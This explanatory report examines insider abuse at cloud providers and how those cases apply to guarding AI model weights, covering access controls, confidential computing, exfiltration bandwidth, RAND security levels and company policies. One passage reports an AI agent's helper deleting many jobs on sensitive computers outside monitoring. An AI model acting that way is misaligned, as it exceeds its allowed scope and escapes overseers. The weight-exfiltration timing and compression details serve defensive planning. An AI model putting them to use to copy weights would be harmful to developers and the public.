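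AWS engaged an outside security firm, NCC Group, in late 2022 for a limited review of the architecture and specific claims about it, according to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023). The firm found no gaps "as a matter of design". According to AWS, the claims NCC Group confirmed include that no cloud employee can log in to the host, or reach content in a machine's own storage or on encrypted volumes, the virtual disks that customers attach. NCC Group describes a design in which a malicious compromise would have about the same effect as a minor hardware fault.

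AWS commissioned the review and chose the claims. A sound design also does not prove that every machine AWS has built since matches it. AWS has added other assurances. Its slides (AWS, 2026) list operator restrictions in its service terms and a white paper on a new isolation component, and mention "mathematical proof of correctness". Such a proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification covers every possible means of access. The service terms may matter as much to customers, who could enforce them if the claims turn out to be false.

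None of the documented cases involved an AWS employee who logged in to a host. The attackers who reached data at Cisco, Ubiquiti and Capital One used those companies' own credentials, which AWS's Nitro system would accept as valid. Nitro therefore protects customers from AWS staff but not from their own engineers.

### Data encrypted while in use

Encryption commonly protects data stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a program must decrypt the data to work on it, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read it from memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory that a customer's program uses and keeps the key inside itself, so an operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

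An operator could also replace the expected software with a program that leaks the customer's data. To let the customer detect this, the chip signs a statement that identifies the software running on the machine, a step called attestation. The customer releases the key that unlocks its data only if the statement matches the software it expects.

AWS uses the term "confidential computing" more broadly, applying it to the protection in every Nitro machine and offering attestation through additional tools. One service sold under that name may therefore depend on a chip maker's hardware and another on the cloud company's own design.

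In 2025 researchers showed that a person with physical access to a machine could defeat the protection in several widely used processors. Data-centre technicians have that access, so customers still have to trust the provider's physical security. Google says it has six layers of physical controls and lets technicians reach machines only for a valid business reason, but Google is again the only source for this.

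Confidential computing also makes repairs harder. If only the florist could have unlocked her files, the engineer would have been unable to read her letters or fix her invoices.

### Microsoft's engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To meet this rule, Microsoft used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who typed the commands for the engineers.

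When an engineer in China filed a ticket, an escort accepted it and joined the engineer on a video call. The engineer described the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. About 50 escorts at one contractor, Insight Global, handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

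This resembles multi-party approval, since no engineer could act alone. But a second person protects a system only if they understand what they are approving. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He thought an engineer could do only limited damage, and said the escort provided "a recording and a witness". That might help a later investigation. An escort who spoke anonymously thought malicious code would eventually be discovered, but did not know whether this would be before it did damage.

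Microsoft chose escorts largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for the company, said that hiring US citizens to do the work directly would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". US government guidance on maintenance work already recommended that escorts be technically qualified.

Microsoft responded that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that an internal review called Lockbox checked requests. It would not explain how the review worked. It also said it had told the government about escorts, but its 2025 security plan, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China.

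Three days after the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds. ProPublica then reported that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for other parts of the government, and the company suggested it would stop using Chinese staff there too. ProPublica also reported that in August the Defense Department sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation.

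The department's September rules addressed both weaknesses. According to ProPublica, they barred staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers must also log who gave each command, who escorted them and what they changed. Congress wrote the ban into a defence law. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) dates President Trump's signature to 18 December 2025. ProPublica reported that the law covers people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and requires regular briefings to Congress.

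The concern was that Chinese law would make it hard for the engineers to refuse a request from the security services. There is no public evidence that any of them abused the arrangement. The department told ProPublica, for a podcast published in July 2026, that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

Outside reviewers can also struggle to check a provider's controls. In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.” They Approved It Anyway* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), ProPublica reported that government evaluators complained in 2024 about a lack of detailed security documentation for another Microsoft cloud product. The government authorised it even though the reviewers could not vouch for its security.

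### Emergencies, costs and the authors of the controls

Every provider needs a way into its systems when the access controls break. If the approval service fails, Czapiński and Wolafka would let an engineer give a written reason and ask to act alone, and they thought this should probably alert security staff. If the proxy fails, the engineer can temporarily return to direct access. By 2024 Google allowed command-line access without approval only when staff were locked out of its systems. It keeps the keys for this access offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

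A dishonest engineer could invent or cause an emergency to get access, but doing so would draw attention. Google says emergency access to its most critical services is so rare that a security team checks every grant. A smaller provider whose staff use emergency access every week would have much more trouble spotting a false emergency.

The controls also slow work down and cost money. Beekley (2022) reports in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that most outages follow changes to live systems, and that automation cannot handle every change, particularly during an incident. Google runs some untrusted programs inside a protective barrier, which can cut efficiency by a double-digit percentage. Keeping sensitive programs on separate machines leaves some capacity idle. Google can spread the cost of building proxies over thousands of engineers, which a company the size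 of Opexus cannot, but Opexus could probably have afforded to require two people to delete a live database.

Controls built in software also shift trust to the people who write and run it. An engineer who maintains a safe proxy could change it to let his own requests through. Czapiński and Wolafka addressed this by making the proxy's engineers use a proxy too, with a colleague's approval. This leaves far fewer people to trust, but two of them could still collude to defeat it.

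Google has not finished applying the controls. It says some services need more time to adopt the latest versions. It names file-storage and database products among those with the strongest protection but does not give a full list, so outsiders cannot tell how well each service that holds personal messages is protected.

### Which control stops which abuse

The ratings in the table are judgements from how each control works, since providers have not published results for abuse.

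| Control | Reading private data | Copying data for someone else | Deleting data or demanding a ransom | Selling access | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access that expires | Stops it after the task ends | Stops it after the task ends | Stops most former staff | A sold login works only during a grant | Abuse during the task |
| Multi-party approval | Partial, since a false reason may pass | Good against bulk copying | Strong | Partial | Careless, unqualified or complicit approvers |
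| Reviewed software and safe proxies | Limits what staff can see | Good against bulk copying | Strong | Limits what a buyer gets | A few lookups at a time, and emergency routes |
| Logs shown to the customer | Reveals it afterwards | Reveals it afterwards | Little use | May reveal lookups afterwards | Customers who do not read them |
| Customer approval | Stops staff with no open case | Stops staff with no open case | Partial | Stops lookups the customer has not approved | Anything after consent |
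| No operator login | Stops the cloud company's staff on the host | Stops the cloud company's staff on the host | Little | A sold staff login does not open customers' machines | The customer's own staff and keys |
| Confidential computing | Stops operators from reading memory | Stops operators from copying readable data | None | A sold operator login shows only scrambled memory | Physical access, and the customer's own staff |

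## What the cases show for those who hold model weights

Providers built most of these controls to protect millions of separate customer records. The weights of an advanced AI model are a single body of data, so a thief who copies it once has all of it. The developer, the cloud companies that serve the model to customers, and the data centre operators all store or run the weights on their systems. None of their staff are publicly known to have stolen such weights, so these cases apply to them only by analogy.

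The incentive to steal weights is large. The US research organisation RAND cited estimates in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and, by RAND's estimate, can run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the copy or impose its safeguards on it.

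### What carries over from the earlier cases

A login left active after an employee leaves could do more harm at an AI developer than it did at Cisco. Within two weeks, Cisco had rebuilt the machines that Sudhish Ramesh deleted, but a former engineer who copied a model would keep it. Making access expire reduces this risk. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that privileged cloud users had to log in again every hour, and that only devices it managed could connect to systems containing weights. A delay in revoking access after a dismissal is also a risk. Muneeb Akhter still had access for about an hour after Opexus dismissed him, which can be long enough to copy a large model.

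Access to model weights is easier to limit to what each job requires than access to customer data. A support engineer does not know in advance which customers' files will need repair, but a developer knows where its weights are and who has a reason to use them. According to RAND, people use weights often, but most uses do not require the ability to read the whole file freely. Researchers can send the model prompts, or run experiments through a program that returns results but not the file. However, in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. He expected this to become rarer.

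Foreign states could also recruit staff with access to model weights, and such a recruit would need to succeed only once. Bader Binasaker, by contrast, needed Twitter's staff to keep looking up user data, and each lookup left a log entry. Several of the 38 ways of stealing weights that RAND lists involve people, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Hiring checks address only the last of these. Nothing in the record suggests that Twitter could have found a problem with Ali Alzabarah when it hired him, because the Saudis approached him later.

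Cases of bribed contractors are harder to apply to model weights. Coinbase's support agents allegedly sold photographs of their screens, a method too slow to work for weights. If each photograph showed 2,500 bytes, copying a one-terabyte model (a trillion bytes) would require 400 million photographs. At 200 a day, the rate alleged against one agent, that would take about 5,500 years.

A contractor could still sell access to the machines, or to the model itself. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. The key gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's report. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that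 nobody had reached the weights.

A bribe of $2 million would be about 1% of the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra, and more than a technician might earn in a decade. Buyers of model weights could therefore outbid salaries even more easily than at Coinbase, and higher pay would do even less to prevent a sale.

Those who hold model weights also risk discovering abuse late. Google took about 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's copying. AI developers now monitor far more than Google did in 2010, but gaps remain. The same blog post describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive group of computers. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI. The company found out only because one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of jobs, and it might not have noticed if the helper had copied something instead.

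The most common motive in the earlier cases was to look into particular people's lives, as David Barksdale, the dismissed Facebook engineers and the men at Ring did. Staff cannot do that by browsing model weights, which are files of learned numbers, so fewer will be tempted to abuse their access. Those who are tempted will more often have a buyer, a future employer or a government in mind, which gives them a reason to plan carefully.

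### How weights differ from customers' records

Once someone copies a model's weights, the holder cannot recall them. Twitter could close an account and Coinbase could reimburse a customer, but a developer cannot make leaked weights useless the way a customer can by changing a leaked password. RAND describes the leak of Meta's language model as irreversible. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, which limits the commercial damage, but a model that could help someone build a weapon when it was stolen can still do so.

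Access to weights is easier to monitor because so few people need the raw file. At the invented provider with 100,000 lookups a day, reviewers had more false alarms than they could handle. If staff at a developer asked to read the raw weights 20 times a day, one reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each request and finish within a working day.

Software is harder to monitor, because every machine that runs the model has to load the weights first. A thief who uses a program's credentials will look like that program, as Paige Thompson did when she used the credentials of Capital One's firewall. An alarm based on who reads the file would miss this, so a custodian also needs one based on where the data go.

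Having many custodians weakens all of these advantages. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main models directly and through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and ran versions for the US government on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Another organisation's staff maintain the machines that hold each copy. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as well protected as they are at the weakest of these organisations.

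An online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the policy's promise of protection against corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run Anthropic's models on their own machines. There is no public evidence that any of these companies has tried to take a customer's model, and one that did would lose a great deal of business if it were caught. A technician acting alone seems a more realistic worry.

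Such a technician can have physical access to the machine without permission to read the data on it. Whether that distinction protects the weights depends on how well the cloud company isolates its hosts from its own staff and whether the weights stay encrypted while in use. Some of the controls Anthropic lists, such as approving the software on employees' computers, apply only to its own workforce, not to a technician employed by another company.

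### How long a model takes to copy

Model weights are large files, so custodians can slow theft by limiting the speed of outbound connections, a defence that Twitter and Google did not have. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, it takes a little over nine days.

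| Speed of the outgoing connection | One terabyte | Five terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 46 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 15 months |

This is why developers limit outgoing traffic. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it said its security systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. It called the controls "preliminary" but expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had got deep into its systems.

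The limit only gives the custodian more time to notice a theft. The quickest discovery of copying in the earlier cases, at xAI, took about three weeks. At 10 megabits a second, a thief could copy the one-terabyte model twice in that period. For a single copy to take the 19 months that Ding went unnoticed, the limit would have to be about 0.16 megabits a second, slower than an early home broadband line. A custodian that notices unusual traffic within a day can set a far higher limit, so the limit and the alarm have to be designed together.

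A popular service also has to send out its answers. If a million people use the model at once and each receives 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes a token, the answers total 1.6 gigabits a second. At that rate, the one-terabyte model could be sent out in about 83 minutes. A cap on the company's total traffic would therefore have to be too high to protect the weights. Each route out of the systems that hold weights needs its own limit, which should be tight on any route that has no reason to carry much data.

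Thieves can also shrink the file. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one halves the copying time, usually with a small loss of quality. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed version, and people still recognised it.

Limiting or monitoring outgoing traffic does not stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a disk. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and filling it at 100 megabytes a second takes less than three hours. Muneeb Akhter took his employer's files on a USB stick. Custodians have to stop this in other ways, for example by blocking USB ports on machines that can reach the weights, tracking every disk until it is destroyed, and encrypting the stored weights with a key that technicians do not have.

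### What RAND's five levels mean

RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five groups by their resources, and defined a security level for each. A custodian at a given level should be able to stop the matching group. The right-hand column below is a judgement about which documented case comes closest.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None in this record |
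| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Paige Thompson's search for badly configured firewalls |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti; the buyers of Coinbase's records |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Perhaps the Saudi recruitment at Twitter |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None in this record |

Level 3 covers both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs. Defending against an employee who works for a capable state would require a higher level, because the state can supply money, tools and a safe place to go afterwards. The attackers RAND groups under level 3 also vary widely. RAND rated each group by its most capable member, so a custodian that formally meets the level may still find some insiders much harder to stop than others.

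In a newsletter, RAND also suggested that developers could immediately reduce the number of people authorised to access weights, set up insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. The earlier cases, especially Facebook's, most clearly support reducing the number of people with access.

No later set of security levels for weights appears to have replaced RAND's. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted RAND's levels to know-how, meaning the techniques and designs that make models better. They found that know-how is much harder to guard than weights because a few lines of code or a short conversation can give it away. This matches the cases at AI companies so far, in which Ding took documents and a recorder was placed at OpenAI to catch conversations.

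The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading AI companies at about level 3 on RAND's scale. Readers cannot check this estimate because no developer has published an outside audit against that scale. Anthropic's own account of what it can stop is more modest.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third "AI Safety Level" to a model for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The level came with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. The controls were meant to protect the weights against most attackers not working for a state.

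That same month, Anthropic narrowed the promise. According to its public log of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out these levels, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). From that date, the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

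The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broad. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defines them as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The definition depends on access, not skill, so a careless technician with the right login would count. Barksdale, Alzabarah and Sharp all held equivalent access at their companies, so the exclusion covers most of the people a custodian of model weights would worry about after reading these cases.

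Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls, and several would hinder an insider with a valid login. For example, a second employee must approve requests to access the weights, and technical rules stop anyone from writing them to storage outside the company's protected area. Anthropic leaves sophisticated insiders out of the standard's scope, so it does not claim it could stop them. This is more candid than a broad promise it could not keep, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month the company first had to meet it.

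*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still treated sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods of attack as out of scope, and the company said that no frontier developer could stop them. It expected the problem to get harder as more cloud providers, with uneven security, began to run its models. It also said that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers block other ways of getting a model to do harmful work, a reason with no parallel in the earlier cases.

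Anthropic has since set public goals that bear directly on insiders. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres to the improvements it wants mostly in place by July 2027, because it is building more data centres of its own. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to be using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. The company reports progress on these goals and can change them.

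The most demanding proposal in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a non-binding recommendation for all AI developers. It says that once AI can do the work of whole research teams, developers should be able to show that even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. For the same stage, the policy recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone, because if one developer slowed down by itself, less careful rivals would set the pace.

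### OpenAI, Google and the new legal duties

OpenAI describes its aims more broadly. After the recorder was found in its conference room, it said that its security programme was designed to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", the Los Angeles Times reported. This does not contradict Anthropic's view that no developer meets that bar, because a programme can be designed for a threat without being able to stop it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, required stronger security for models with dangerous capabilities but described it mostly in general principles.

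The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security of about RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It argued, as Anthropic later did, that one company's security achieves much less if other companies do not take similar measures. Developers revise such documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force at OpenAI or Google.

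Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to run background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognise insider threats. They also agree to report a theft of weights to regulators within days. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already requires adequate security for the most capable models, and companies can use the code to show compliance.

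Background checks that went back far enough would have flagged the Akhter brothers, but probably not Ding, Sharp or Alzabarah, none of whom is known to have had a criminal record when hired.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but lets them choose the controls. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed widening the definition to include any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights.

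A thief may hold a stolen model for months before anyone is harmed, and Californian law would let the developer say nothing during that time. Several of the earlier abuses became public only through leaks and lawsuits. A duty to report every theft would make it harder for developers to keep thefts of model weights secret.

### Whether a state would recruit someone or break in

Some security specialists think insiders are the most likely way for a state to obtain a model. As holders of model weights improve their defences against hackers, people who already have logins become more valuable to attackers. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but not that they are the main one. Only two of the 32 experts specialised in insider threats, and the group's opinions varied widely on methods such as bribery and placing candidates in jobs.

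The Twitter case is the best evidence that a state will recruit staff at a technology company. One government did so there to get information that it could not easily get otherwise. The CIA case is a closer parallel to the theft of weights, because the agency lost a valuable collection of software. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began to publish them in March 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022. The CIA's own review concluded that if he had given the tools to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known they were gone.

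Others think that outside intrusion matters more, and most of the counts support them. Deliberate misuse of access makes up only a small share of the breaches Verizon counted, and outsiders took NovelAI's models. Most of RAND's 38 attack methods are technical, and it names Google and Microsoft among the victims of severe breaches. But ordinary breaches are weak evidence about a state that has picked one target and can wait, because criminals mostly want whatever is easy to steal, and weights are hard to steal.

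Public evidence is not enough to prove whether states prefer to recruit insiders or to hack. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Those experts may well know the answer, but they have not published the numbers.

The clean record on weights is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ten developers have each held advanced models for four years, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing its weights to an insider. That rate would produce a theft among the ten about once every five years, but the chance of no thefts in the four years would still be about 45%. At 5% a year, it would be about 13%. These figures assume that every theft comes to light, and the CIA's experience suggests that some would not.

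The few dozen abuses in the record show how insiders can work, but not how often a given custodian should expect such abuse. They also overrepresent careless people such as Ramesh and Thompson, who left evidence bearing their names. A recruit with a professional handler would probably be harder to trace.

Custodians can take many of the most useful steps without settling the argument. A hacker inside a developer's network usually needs an employee's credentials to reach the weights. Cutting the number of people with access, requiring a second person's approval and limiting outgoing traffic therefore hinder thieves with stolen logins as well as dishonest employees. The argument matters more when deciding how much to spend on vetting staff and how much on finding software flaws.

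### The cost to research and to whistleblowers

Tight security slows work, and AI developers compete on speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting know-how against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some measures could take years to prepare and need government help.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how hard it is to isolate networks. In May 2026, it postponed an attempt to model its work under extreme security, and said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it did not publish the result. It had also set aside the matching physical security in favour of other work, though it planned to run some models in isolated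 environments soon.

Google is accepting some loss of openness. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in February 2026 that its open environments "will become more constrained". Engineers already did their most sensitive work in rooms where they could not bring outside phones or computers. One reason was that an engineer in India had photographed details of a future phone chip on his screen and later posted such material online.

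The objection about research applies much more to know-how than to weights. Researchers need to discuss methods, read each other's code and compare results, so restricting what teams can share will slow them. Few need to hold the raw weights file, and a program that runs their experiments without releasing it hinders them little. A developer that lacks the resources to lock down everything could reasonably start with the weights.

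Blocking copies of model weights hardly affects whistleblowers, but searching everyone's activity does. An employee who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model needs a document or their own testimony, and has no use for the weights. The records Anthropic wants to assemble by January 2027 could reveal a thief, but they might also reveal who opened a safety report the day before a newspaper quoted it.

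The cases illustrate both the value of such warnings and the risk to people who give them. Whistleblowers reported an abuse at Ring and weak controls at Twitter. ByteDance hunted for a journalist's source, and a company could easily describe such a hunt as an insider-threat investigation.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the executive responsible for the policy must also go to a board member. Former staff may raise safety concerns publicly even if they have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 legally protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the gravest risks, which leaves out many engineers who might see a problem first.

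These rules protect people after they speak out, but staff may keep quiet if they think the company can identify them. Custodians could reduce that fear by letting security staff freely check who had accessed the weights, but requiring them to get approval from someone outside the company's management before searching an employee's messages for contact with a journalist or regulator.
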